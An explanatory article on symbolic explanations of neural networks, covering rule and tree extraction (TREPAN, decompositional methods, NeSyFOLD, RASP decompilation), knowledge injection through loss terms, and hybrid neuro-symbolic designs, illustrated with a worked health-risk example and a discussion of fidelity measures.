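# Extraction, injection and hybrid designs for symbolic explanations of neural networks

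## What are extraction, injection and hybrid design?

A symbolic explanation of a neural network describes the network's behaviour in rules, trees, formulas or programs whose parts have stated meanings. Researchers obtain such explanations in three ways. Extraction derives a symbolic description from a trained network without changing the network. Injection makes a network respect given symbolic knowledge through its training or structure. A hybrid design includes a symbolic step in computing each prediction.

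Interest in these methods goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which chained together rules that people had written. One of them, the medical program MYCIN, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. Artificial intelligence largely gave up this ability with neural networks, which learn from examples. They handle images, speech and noisy records far better than hand-written rules did, but they have no chain of rules to show. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed the attempts to recover one for modern deep networks and formally defined extraction, injection and hybrid design. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) recognised only extraction and injection in an earlier review, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*.

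### Why weights do not read as reasons

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples.

Consider a network that predicts whether a patient's health risk is high or low from age, smoking and blood pressure. An invented version, small enough to write out in full, has two neurons between the inputs and the output. Let *a* be the patient's age minus 60, divided by 10. Let *b* be the blood pressure minus 140, divided by 10, and let *s* be 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. Then:

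```
h1 = max(0,  0.6a + 1.0s + 0.5b)
h2 = max(0, -0.4a + 0.8s + 0.2b)
z  = h1 - 0.7·h2 - 0.5
```

The network outputs "high" when the score *z* is above zero.

Even with every weight visible, it is hard to say how smoking affects the network's score. Smoking increases h1, which raises the score, but it also increases h2, which lowers it. The net effect depends on the other two inputs, age and blood pressure. For a 45-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120, the score is −0.64. For a smoker of the same age and blood pressure it is −1.20, so the network rates the smoker as safer. No single weight shows this odd result, which appears only when someone computes the score for that patient.

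Stan and colleagues give three reasons why deep networks are harder to explain than older models. First, their behaviour depends on millions of parameters or more at once. Second, their layers apply a series of nonlinear transformations, so local changes interact in complicated ways. Third, they can learn correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people affected.

It would help if individual neurons stood for things with names, and some may. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an easy case, a neuron that would be active for the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and move the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher changes its value. But they report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example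 of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. This need not be a fault in training. A network can store more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap, which works as long as most features are rare and the network can tolerate some interference.

Finding a concept inside a network does not explain the network's output either. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activity of one layer to see whether that layer carries some piece of information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a successful probe does not show how the network uses the information to reach its output. A probe might recover "smoker" perfectly from h1 and h2 in some group of patients, but the doctor still would not know whether smoking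 counted for or against them.

### What makes a representation symbolic

Numbers are also symbols in a sense, so a definition of symbolic representation has to distinguish a rule from an array of weights. Ciatto and colleagues adopt three requirements from earlier work. A symbolic representation needs a set of symbols. It also needs precise grammatical rules for combining them in possibly infinite ways. Finally, every elementary symbol and every permitted combination must be able to have a meaning, in that it refers to something in the domain.

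The arrays inside a network typically fail the second requirement because the designer fixes their size when building the model. The patient above enters the network as three numbers, say (67, 1, 150), and the array has no grammar for adding "unless she stopped smoking ten years ago". It does meet part of the third requirement, since each position has a clear meaning. Ciatto and colleagues call such a representation local. In the next layer, the same patient is represented by the pair h1 = 1.92 and h2 = 0.72. Neither number measures anything a doctor could name, and the two have meaning only together. This is a distributed representation, and it fails the third requirement as well as the second.

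The expression "age > 60 AND smoker" meets all three. "AND" can join it to any number of other conditions, and anyone who knows the patient can say whether the result is true.

Researchers have long disagreed about how deep this difference goes. Van Gelder (1990), in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic*, described one camp that treated distribution as an implementation detail, on top of which symbolic mechanisms could run, and another that saw a fundamental divide. The title indicates that van Gelder took the second view. Whatever a network's numbers might implement, an explanation needs to present them in a form with stated meanings.

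Ciatto and colleagues themselves relax the standard when they define extraction, using "symbolic" roughly as a synonym for "intelligible" and accepting even plain readable text as output. The strict test is therefore useful for excluding arrays, but less useful for deciding which readable outputs to include. A rule with forty conditions is also symbolic, and Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form does not guarantee that anyone will understand the result.

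### Rules, rule lists and decision trees

The basic unit is the IF-THEN rule. Stan and colleagues give a toy example: IF age > 60 AND smoker = yes THEN risk = high. Each condition compares one input with a constant and is either true or false, so the rule belongs to propositional logic, the simplest kind of logic.

A decision tree arranges such conditions as a branching sequence of tests. Here is one for the health-risk problem:

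```
age > 60?
  no  -> low
  yes -> smoker?
           yes -> high
           no  -> blood pressure > 140?
                    yes -> high
                    no  -> low
```

Each path from the top (the root) to an outcome (a leaf) is a rule, so this tree contains four.

The same content can be written as a rule list, a series of rules in a fixed order where the first one that applies determines the output: IF age ≤ 60 THEN low; ELSE IF smoker THEN high; ELSE IF blood pressure > 140 THEN high; ELSE low. The second rule is shorter than its counterpart in the tree because the first rule already covers everyone aged 60 or under. Quoted alone, "IF smoker THEN high" wrongly implies that the output for a 45-year-old smoker is high, when the list gives low.

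A rule set is a collection of rules that a person can read in any order, so each rule must include all its own conditions. In this case two rules are enough: IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high, and IF age > 60 AND blood pressure > 140 THEN high, with "low" as the default. Both can apply to the same patient without conflict because both predict "high". If they had different conclusions, the set would also need a way to choose between them.

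Rule lists and trees have the same expressive power in theory, and Ciatto and colleagues note that one can generally convert either into the other. The two forms differ in how much a reader has to keep in mind at once.

Another form is the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. For example, "at least 2 of (age > 60, smoker, blood pressure > 140)" abbreviates three pairs of conditions joined by OR. An M-of-N rule somewhat resembles a neuron, which also adds up contributions from several inputs, and Ciatto and colleagues suggest this is why some extraction methods use it.

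Explanations can also be global, covering a model's whole behaviour, or local, covering a single prediction. The tree above is a global explanation, and the path that a 67-year-old smoker takes through it (over 60, smoker, therefore high) is a local one. Some methods, such as LIME, produce only local explanations. LIME makes small changes to one input, measures the effect on the prediction, and fits a simple linear model around that input.

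The other distinction is timing. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate procedure to a model that has already been trained. Explanation by design builds the model to be readable, or at least constrained, from the start. Extraction is post-hoc, while hybrids are by design. Injection is harder to classify. Ciatto and colleagues discuss it with the by-design methods because it happens early, but they also remark that altering a model to behave like a more interpretable one involves no explanation as such.

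### The formal definitions

For extraction, let *f* be the trained network and *S* a space of possible symbolic descriptions, such as all decision trees over the inputs. In the definition of Stan and colleagues, a procedure is extraction if it leaves *f* unchanged, if it returns some *s* in *S* whose predictions approximate those of *f* on a target range of cases, and if *s* has explicit meanings that a human can interpret. The description *s* is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network:

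fidelity = (number of cases where *s*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of cases)

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. When the network is wrong about a patient, a faithful surrogate is wrong in the same way.

Ciatto and colleagues define extraction similarly, as an algorithm that takes a trained predictor and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting its behaviour with high fidelity. They conclude that the extracted knowledge should itself work as a predictor, so that a person or program could give it a new case and expect the network's answer.

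Injection starts from a set of symbolic conditions *C*, which people supply. Stan and colleagues count a learner as injection if it uses at least one of three routes. The first changes the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss, to

L(θ) + λ·L_sym(θ; C)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, L_sym measures how badly the network violates the conditions, and λ sets how much those violations matter. The second route restricts the architecture so that the network's computations have to respect *C*. The third uses a structured teacher, such as a rule set or a tree, whose answers the network learns to reproduce.

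Work on injection is decades old. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system, KBANN, in which the designer lays out neurons and connections to mirror given rules. For a rule such as "A if B and C", the neuron for A receives connections from the neurons for B and C, with weights that make the forward pass imitate the logical inference.

A hybrid computes its prediction as *R*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is a neural network that processes the input *x* and *R* is a symbolic operator that works on the result. The operator can evaluate rules, run a short program or follow a path through a graph of facts. Stan and colleagues allow neural and symbolic steps to alternate, as long as the symbolic steps are part of the computation. A trace is the record of the rules, tests or steps that the model used for one prediction. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues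 describe such a system for images, in which a neural detector finds the parts of objects and a logic network on top of it reasons about which parts belong to which kinds of object.

Ciatto and colleagues have no separate category for hybrids. Their definition of injection covers any procedure that makes predictions "computed as a function of, or made consistent with" given symbolic knowledge, and the first half of that phrase is broad enough to include many hybrids. But the knowledge must be given, which they take to mean that users provide it. A model that learns its own rules from data and then applies them to each case fits neither of their two definitions well. Unlike the other two categories, the third category in *Symbols and Neurons* captures whether the model still uses symbols when it makes a prediction, although surveys disagree about where some designs belong.

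### One health-risk model, three treatments

Extraction begins when the two-neuron network is already finished. An analyst runs it on a collection of patients, records its outputs and fits a description to them. Suppose the result is the decision tree given earlier. Ten patients are enough to show how the comparison works:

| Age | Smoker | Blood pressure | Network score | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
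| 67 | yes | 150 | 0.92 | high | high |
| 45 | no | 120 | −0.64 | low | low |
| 72 | no | 150 | 0.72 | high | high |
| 64 | no | 130 | −0.50 | low | low |
| 52 | yes | 130 | −1.12 | low | low |
| 55 | yes | 170 | 0.58 | high | **low** |
| 62 | yes | 120 | −0.60 | low | **high** |
| 70 | yes | 135 | 0.64 | high | high |
| 58 | no | 145 | −0.50 | low | low |
| 68 | no | 125 | −0.50 | low | low |

The tree matches the network on eight of the ten patients, a fidelity of 80%. The earlier "2 of 3" rule is shorter but reaches 90%. It matches the network on the 55-year-old and misses only the 62-year-old. So the same network has at least two readable approximations, and they disagree about a patient.

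The doctor receives a one-page summary of a model whose behaviour has not changed. The summary can also miss part of that behaviour without lowering its fidelity score. As shown above, the network gives a 45-year-old smoker a lower score than a non-smoker, but both scores count as "low", so a surrogate that copies only the final answer need not reproduce the difference.

Now suppose the doctor disagrees with the result for the 62-year-old smoker. The doctor thinks anyone over 60 who smokes is at high risk, whatever their blood pressure. Ciatto and colleagues describe a loop in which people extract knowledge from a network, correct it, and inject the corrected knowledge back. Here, injection means retraining the network with the rule "IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high" in the loss.

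How far that works depends on λ. Let *p* be the probability of high risk that the network assigns to this patient, and suppose the training record for the patient says "low". A common penalty for the wrong answer is then −log(1 − *p*), and a matching penalty for breaking the rule is −log *p*. If training could set *p* for this patient freely, it would minimise

−log(1 − *p*) − λ·log *p*

and the minimum lies at *p* = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5 the probability settles at one third, and the network goes on answering "low" in defiance of the rule. With λ = 2 it settles at two thirds, and the rule wins over the record. Stan and colleagues make the general point that a larger λ buys compliance, possibly at the cost of accuracy if the rule is incomplete or wrong, and that penalties of this kind do not guarantee that the network satisfies the rule.

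The designer can restrict the architecture by forbidding negative weights on every path from the smoking input to the output, so that smoking can never lower anyone's score. This rules out the −0.7 in the original network and permanently removes the anomaly about young smokers. With a structured teacher, the doctor's rules would instead label many patients, perhaps including some with no recorded outcome, and the network would learn from those labels.

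Each of these routes gives the doctor a network that is still made of weights, along with the rule the doctor already had and some evidence or a guarantee about how well the network follows it. The rule doesn't explain how the network treats patients the rule doesn't cover.

In a hybrid version of the model, *g* consists of two neurons. One turns age into a degree of "older" between 0 and 1, and the other turns blood pressure into a degree of "hypertensive". Training sets where each degree passes 0.5, for example at age 60 and at a blood pressure of 140. The symbolic operator *R* then applies two rules, "older AND smoker" and "older AND hypertensive". It multiplies degrees for AND, takes the larger of the two results, and outputs "high" if that exceeds 0.5.

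For the 67-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150, reasonable settings for the two neurons give "older" a degree of 0.80 and "hypertensive" 0.73. The first rule comes to 0.80 and the second to 0.59, so the answer is high and the first rule decided it. The doctor receives that trace with each prediction. Deleting the second rule would drop the 72-year-old non-smoker's score from 0.67 to zero, because the score comes entirely from that rule.

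### The standing of a rule under each approach

All three designs can show the doctor the same rule, "IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high". The case of the 62-year-old smoker illustrates how the rule's role differs between them.

If the sentence is an extracted rule, it approximately describes the network. The network outputs "low" for this patient, so the description is wrong about this case and needs to be improved. Even a description with perfect fidelity on every recorded patient would show only that its outputs match the network's. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural understanding, which rests on pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns how the model computes its outputs. A tree fitted to a network's outputs provides behavioural evidence.

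As an injected rule, the sentence states how someone wanted the network to behave. If the network answers "low", training did not fully instil the rule, and if it answers "high", its output matches the rule in this case, for reasons that may or may not resemble the rule. Stan and colleagues list this among the limitations of penalties in the loss, which confirm that the output follows the rule but don't reveal the internal mechanism.

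The hybrid cannot compute its prediction without the rule, so the remaining doubt is about what the rule's words mean. In this rule, "older" means whatever the neuron behind it has learned. If training had put the neuron's halfway point at 64 instead of 60, this patient would get a degree of 0.40 and the answer "low". The model would have followed its rule exactly, but a doctor who took "older" to mean "over 60" would have misunderstood the rule.

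## How are rules and trees extracted from a trained network?

Extraction methods differ mainly in how much of the network they use. A pedagogical method only queries the network. It feeds in cases, records the outputs, and fits rules or a tree to them. A decompositional method reads the weights, derives rules for each neuron, and combines them into rules that run from the inputs to the output. An eclectic method mixes the two. The names come from a 1995 taxonomy, and El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) kept them in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, the earliest from 1988.

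### Reading rules off the weights

Take a neuron with three binary inputs, A, B and C, each with a weight of 4. The neuron fires (outputs 1) when the weighted sum reaches 6. One active input gives 4 and two give 8, so the neuron fires when at least two inputs are active.

A subset search works through the combinations from the smallest upwards and keeps each one that guarantees firing. It rejects A, B and C on their own, then accepts all three pairs:

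```
IF A AND B THEN fires
IF A AND C THEN fires
IF B AND C THEN fires
```

The search can skip the combination of all three inputs, because any pair is already sufficient. Since the weights are equal, the three rules compress into one M-of-N rule, "at least 2 of (A, B, C)".

Finding rules takes a little more care when some weights are negative. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, uses a neuron with five inputs whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and which fires when the weights of its active inputs sum to more than 9. A valid rule must hold for any values of the inputs it omits, so the search checks each rule against the least favorable values. "x1 AND x2" gives 10, but an active x5 would lower the sum to 6, so the rule fails. "x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5" is valid. Craven's complete list has two more rules, "x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5" and "x1 AND x2 AND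 x3". All three compress to "x1 AND at least 2 of (x2, x3, NOT x5)". The fourth input has a weight of zero, so it appears in no rule.

Searching for rules is difficult because there are so many candidates. A rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ possible conjunctions. For a single neuron, the sign of each weight shows which requirement could help the neuron fire, which cuts the number to 2ⁿ. Many methods also limit the number of conditions per rule.

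| Inputs | All conjunctions (3ⁿ) | Signs known (2ⁿ) | Signs known, at most 3 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20,876 |

The limit keeps the numbers in the last column manageable, but it can make the search miss rules. Suppose a neuron has 20 equally weighted inputs and fires when at least 10 are active. A search limited to three conditions per rule finds nothing. An unlimited search would return 184,756 rules with ten conditions each, too many to read. The M-of-N form replaces them with one rule, "at least 10 of these 20 inputs are active."

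M-of-N rules can shorten both the search and the extracted rules. Craven describes a method by Towell and Shavlik that groups a neuron's weights into clusters of similar size and treats the inputs within a cluster as interchangeable. The size of the search then depends on the number of clusters, which may be far smaller than the number of inputs. The method suits networks such as KBANN, whose initial weights come from rules and stay fairly well clustered during training. For ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik added a training penalty that pulls the weights into clusters. This makes extraction easier, but it requires changing how the network is trained, so it can't be used to explain an arbitrary existing network.

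In a network with several layers, a decompositional method repeats the analysis for every neuron and then substitutes the hidden neurons' rules into the output neuron's rule. If the output neuron fires when h1 or h2 fires, h1 fires on "A AND B", and h2 fires on "C", the network's rule is "(A AND B) OR C". This works only if each hidden neuron is practically on or off. In the health-risk network, the two hidden neurons output 1.92 and 0.72 for the 67-year-old smoker, and the score depends on the exact amounts, so a rule that recorded only "h1 is on" would lose most of the information that determines the score. Craven adds that this approach produces larger rule sets for larger networks, even when the function they have learned is no more complicated.

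### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree without using the network's weights. TREPAN grows the tree roughly as C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, grows one from data, but its tree learns to reproduce the network's outputs instead of the true answers. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle because it can classify any case, real or invented, and so give TREPAN as many labelled cases as it needs.

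TREPAN first runs every training case through the network and replaces the recorded answer with the network's output. The tree starts as a single leaf, the root, which holds all the cases.

**Choosing a node to expand.** Most tree learners finish one branch before moving to the next. TREPAN expands whichever leaf offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, measured by

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

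where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is estimated on those cases alone. A leaf that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 0.9 has a priority of 0.04. A leaf that receives only 10% of cases with a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

**Generating cases.** An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each test divides the cases again. TREPAN generates extra cases to make up the shortfall. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any test. Suppose 40 training patients reach the node "over 60, non-smoker" in the health-risk tree. TREPAN would generate 960 more non-smokers over 60 and query the network about each one. It draws their values at random from the distribution of each input in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the path.

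To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the best single condition, using C4.5's measure of how cleanly a test separates the classes. It then tries to improve the test by adding conditions. Each addition either keeps M the same or raises it by one, so "2 of (a, b)" can become "2 of (a, b, c)" or "3 of (a, b, c)". An input can appear in at most one M-of-N test on a path, which keeps it easy to generate cases that satisfy every test on that path.

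TREPAN keeps a node as a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all the cases reaching it belong to one class. With the published settings, the estimated probability that the most common class makes up less than 95% of those cases must be below 5%. TREPAN also limits the size of the whole tree, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

They evaluated TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the copying of a gene begins), finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 neurons. All percentages below are for cases held out of training.

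| Task | Cases | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

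The extracted trees were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Node counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat smaller than they are, since one M-of-N test can hold many conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, its promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), its heart and voting trees were slightly larger, and only its protein-coding trees were much smaller (36 against 155).

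On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Since the network was 3.0 points more accurate overall, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on roughly 5.7% of cases. The network was wrong on only 9.4% of cases, so the tree failed to reproduce more than half of the network's mistakes, which are presumably what someone examining the network would most want to find.

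Craven's thesis reports tests of TREPAN on six tasks with parts of the algorithm removed. M-of-N tests usually helped, most of all on promoters, where a tree with a single M-of-N test matched the network better than much larger trees restricted to single conditions. Removing the generated cases lowered fidelity on three tasks, hardly changed it on two, and made the trees considerably better on the sixth, which concerned telephone data. Craven attributes this improvement to TREPAN drawing each input separately, which produces misleading combinations when inputs depend on one another. Growing the tree one level at a time gave almost the same fidelity as using TREPAN's rule for choosing which node to expand, and the rule's main benefit is finer control over the size of the tree.

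The thesis also applied TREPAN to a network that controlled elevators, deciding at each point whether a car should stop or continue. A tree with four tests agreed with the network on 89% to 92% of decisions, depending on the pattern of traffic. Most disagreements came where the network gave the two actions almost equal value, which makes this kind of error less worrying than the one on promoters.

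### Is the network worth the detour?

Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, objects that TREPAN could learn its decision tree directly from the data, since training the tree on the outputs of an imperfect network adds another source of error. As an argument about prediction, this doesn't fit the results above, where the trees learned from networks were at least as accurate as those learned from data. And if the purpose is to explain a particular network, a tree fitted to the data alone doesn't help, because it describes the data rather than the network.

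Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, is eclectic. It runs the training cases through the network and records the inputs and output of every neuron. It then uses C4.5 to fit a small tree to each neuron, turns the trees into rules, and substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, until they refer only to the original inputs. Al Iqbal concedes that these rules would be as incomprehensible as the network, so HERETIC shortens them with a program that simplifies logical formulas. HERETIC avoids searching through combinations of weights, but it still assumes that neurons are on or off, so it needs a network trained with an unusually steep activation function.

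*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes Vidal and Schiffer's result that any random forest or boosted ensemble, both of which combine many trees, can be converted into a single tree of minimal size that gives the same output for every input. Neural networks with continuous inputs are harder to convert exactly. The health-risk network adds age and blood pressure together, so the boundary between "high" and "low" runs diagonally through the space of patients. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a diagonal with steps, and a closer approximation needs more tests.

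A surrogate tree can show where it fits the network badly. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, uses the fidelity at each leaf as the confidence of the explanation. A doctor could then see that one rule matches the network on 99% of the cases it covers and another on only 70%.

Extraction by queries alone no longer needs a purpose-built algorithm. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models and wrote a formula to imitate each. Its formulas reproduced more of the original models' variation than a comparison analyst's did in 28 of the 32 cases. They were least faithful for neural networks, with an average error of 0.269 in log-odds (a rescaled form of probability), against 0.126 for all the models together. The median formula had 128 terms, against 42 for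 the analyst's, so part of the improvement in fit may have come from making the formulas longer and harder to read.

### From pixels to named filters

All these methods depend on inputs that mean something to people, such as age or a vote on a bill. Image networks take pixels as input, and a condition such as "pixel 8,214 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader. It also stops being relevant if the object moves slightly. Extracting rules from image networks therefore requires conditions that are more meaningful than the values of individual pixels.

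Convolutional networks contain filters, small grids of weights that each respond to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in an image. In 2019, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues used these filters to build decision trees that explain a network's predictions through the contributions of object parts, such as a bird's head, instead of pixels.

NeSyFOLD, a framework by Padalkar and colleagues, extracts rules from a trained convolutional network. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) summarises the method. NeSyFOLD runs the images through the trained network and converts the output of each filter in the last convolutional layer to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). This produces a table with one row per image and one column per filter. A rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M then learns rules that predict the class from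 the table. Finally, a labelling algorithm matches each filter in the rules to the visual concepts it responds to and replaces the filter's number with a name.

FOLD-SE-M produces a rule list in which rules can have exceptions. Padalkar and Gupta's example is that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin. An invented equivalent for pictures of rooms is "IF sink AND NOT cooker THEN bathroom". The program first adds conditions that cover many examples of the class and few examples outside it. If the rule still covers too many examples outside the class, the program swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions.

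Rounding the filters' outputs to 1 or 0 discards how strongly each filter responded. To reduce that loss, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a training term that pushes filters towards near-binary outputs and ties them to particular classes. It reported rule sets 53% smaller on average than those of earlier methods, with accuracy 9% higher and a gap of 3% between the rules and the original type of network. The smaller rule sets come from a network trained to be easy to summarise. NeSyFOLD also uses its rules to classify new images, which is one reason it is disputable whether it belongs among extraction methods.

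Vision transformers lack convenient filters. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer through a mechanism called self-attention. Sawant and Krejčí explain that this spreads the information out and makes it hard to find an isolated part of the network that stands for one concept.

Padalkar and Gupta's NeSyViT builds such parts. It replaces the transformer's final classification layer with a newly trained layer of neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The training loss for this layer has three terms. The first makes patterns of activity more similar for images of the same class and more different for images of different classes. The second penalises outputs near 0.5, so that little is lost when outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. The penalty is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.20 for an output of 0.95. The third keeps most neurons inactive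 for any given image, which limits the number of conditions that can enter the rules. FOLD-SE-M then learns from the rounded outputs as before. To name a neuron, the system finds the images that activate it most strongly and checks which labelled objects lie in the areas the transformer attended to.

The combined model was on average a little over 5% more accurate than the standard vision transformer, which is unusual because replacing part of a network with rules tends to reduce accuracy. But this gain is not evidence that the rules describe how the original transformer worked, since a more accurate model must disagree with the original on some images.

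### Rules and programs from language models

*LAMP* (2025) applies the query-only approach to large language models, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. It fits a simple linear model around individual cases, using factors taken from the language model's explanations, so it doesn't produce rules. Two other projects examined the transformer's internals and extracted something closer to rules.

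*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the paper uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features. The rules predict when a feature in a head's output becomes active.

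The rules come from the weights, which give two scores for each combination of a feature on an earlier word and a feature on the current word. The attention score measures how strongly the head attends to the earlier word, and the value score measures how much the earlier word raises or lowers the output feature. If both are high, the output feature becomes active when the earlier word appears somewhere before the current one, which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in the first layer mostly follows the rule "'If' … 'then'".

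If the attention score is high and the value score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the feature, which gives an absence rule. One feature, for example, responds to the end of web addresses, but much less if "twitter" appeared earlier in the text. A person looking only at texts that activate this feature would probably miss the exception. To check that the suppression was real, Friedman and colleagues inserted the suppressing word into texts that normally activated the features, and activity fell further with each added copy. They also found a few counting rules, where activity depends on how often a word has appeared.

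They sampled 100 features from each head and tested whether the skip-gram rules could tell texts that strongly activated a feature from texts that did not activate it. About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of features well. The fit was worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules. This test is fairly easy because it leaves out texts that activate a feature weakly. A hundred rules joined by OR is also a lot to read for one feature of one head, and the rules only predict when the feature is active, not how the rest of the model uses it.

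In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted short programs that describe whole transformers. The programs are in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. These transformers were much smaller, with one to four layers, and each was trained on a single task such as sorting numbers or copying a string.

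Huang and colleagues first translate the transformer into a program with identical behaviour, which is possible if layer normalisation can be replaced by a simpler linear operation. This program is too long to be useful to a reader, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove every part that barely affects the output and, where possible, replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations. They count the result as a success if the program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several output positions, an input counts as a match only if every position matches.

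For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the simplified program has three. It counts how often each character occurs, uses the counts as scores, and outputs the character with the highest score. For a one-layer network trained on the same task, the program shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line version.

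The method's success depended on whether the network had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some networks handled the longer inputs, and the method found short programs for them. It found none for the networks that failed on longer inputs, including those for three further tasks. On a second group of tasks, recognising formal languages such as balanced brackets, 14 networks handled longer inputs, and the method succeeded on nine of them.

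Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on the non-generalising networks to the networks themselves, which probably rely on a mix of shortcuts rather than a short program. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five networks that did generalise, which shows that it can miss a program that exists. At least one of these five failures, on a network for balanced brackets up to three deep, happened because the simplification of layer normalisation didn't hold. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could ever be reduced to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

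## How far can an extracted rule set or tree be trusted to describe the network?

TREPAN's trees matched their networks on 86% to 96% of cases, but a tree with fidelity that high can still describe the network badly in the cases that matter most.

### What the measures record

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list three qualities of an extracted rule set besides accuracy and fidelity. Completeness, which Stan and colleagues call coverage, is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Consistency is how far the rules' predictions stay the same across different training sessions of the network. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. An explanation of one particular network also needs stability, meaning that a second extraction from the same network should give the same rules.

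The two-rule set for the health-risk network shows why coverage should be reported separately from fidelity. Its rules ("over 60 and smoker" and "over 60 and blood pressure above 140") apply to four of the ten patients in the earlier table, so coverage is 40%. They match the network on three of those four. The other six patients get the default answer, "low", which matches the network on five of them. The default therefore accounts for five of the eight matches that make up the 80% fidelity.

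### When the average hides the rare decisions

Suppose a bank's network rejects 40 of 1,000 loan applicants. The surrogate "approve everyone" agrees with the network on the other 960, so it has a fidelity of 96%. It covers every applicant and could hardly be shorter, but it explains no rejection. Here it is beside two invented rule sets that do reject people:

| Surrogate | Applicants rejected | Network's 40 rejections matched | Network's 960 approvals matched | Overall fidelity |
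|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 (0%) | 960 (100%) | 96.0% |
| Strict rules | 50 | 30 (75%) | 940 (97.9%) | 97.0% |
| Loose rules | 90 | 38 (95%) | 908 (94.6%) | 94.6% |

The loose rules have the lowest overall fidelity, yet they identify nearly all of the network's rejections. They also produce many false alarms, as the network rejected only 38 of the 90 people they reject. A rule that approves everyone would have higher overall fidelity, but it would be useless for finding out why the bank turns people down.

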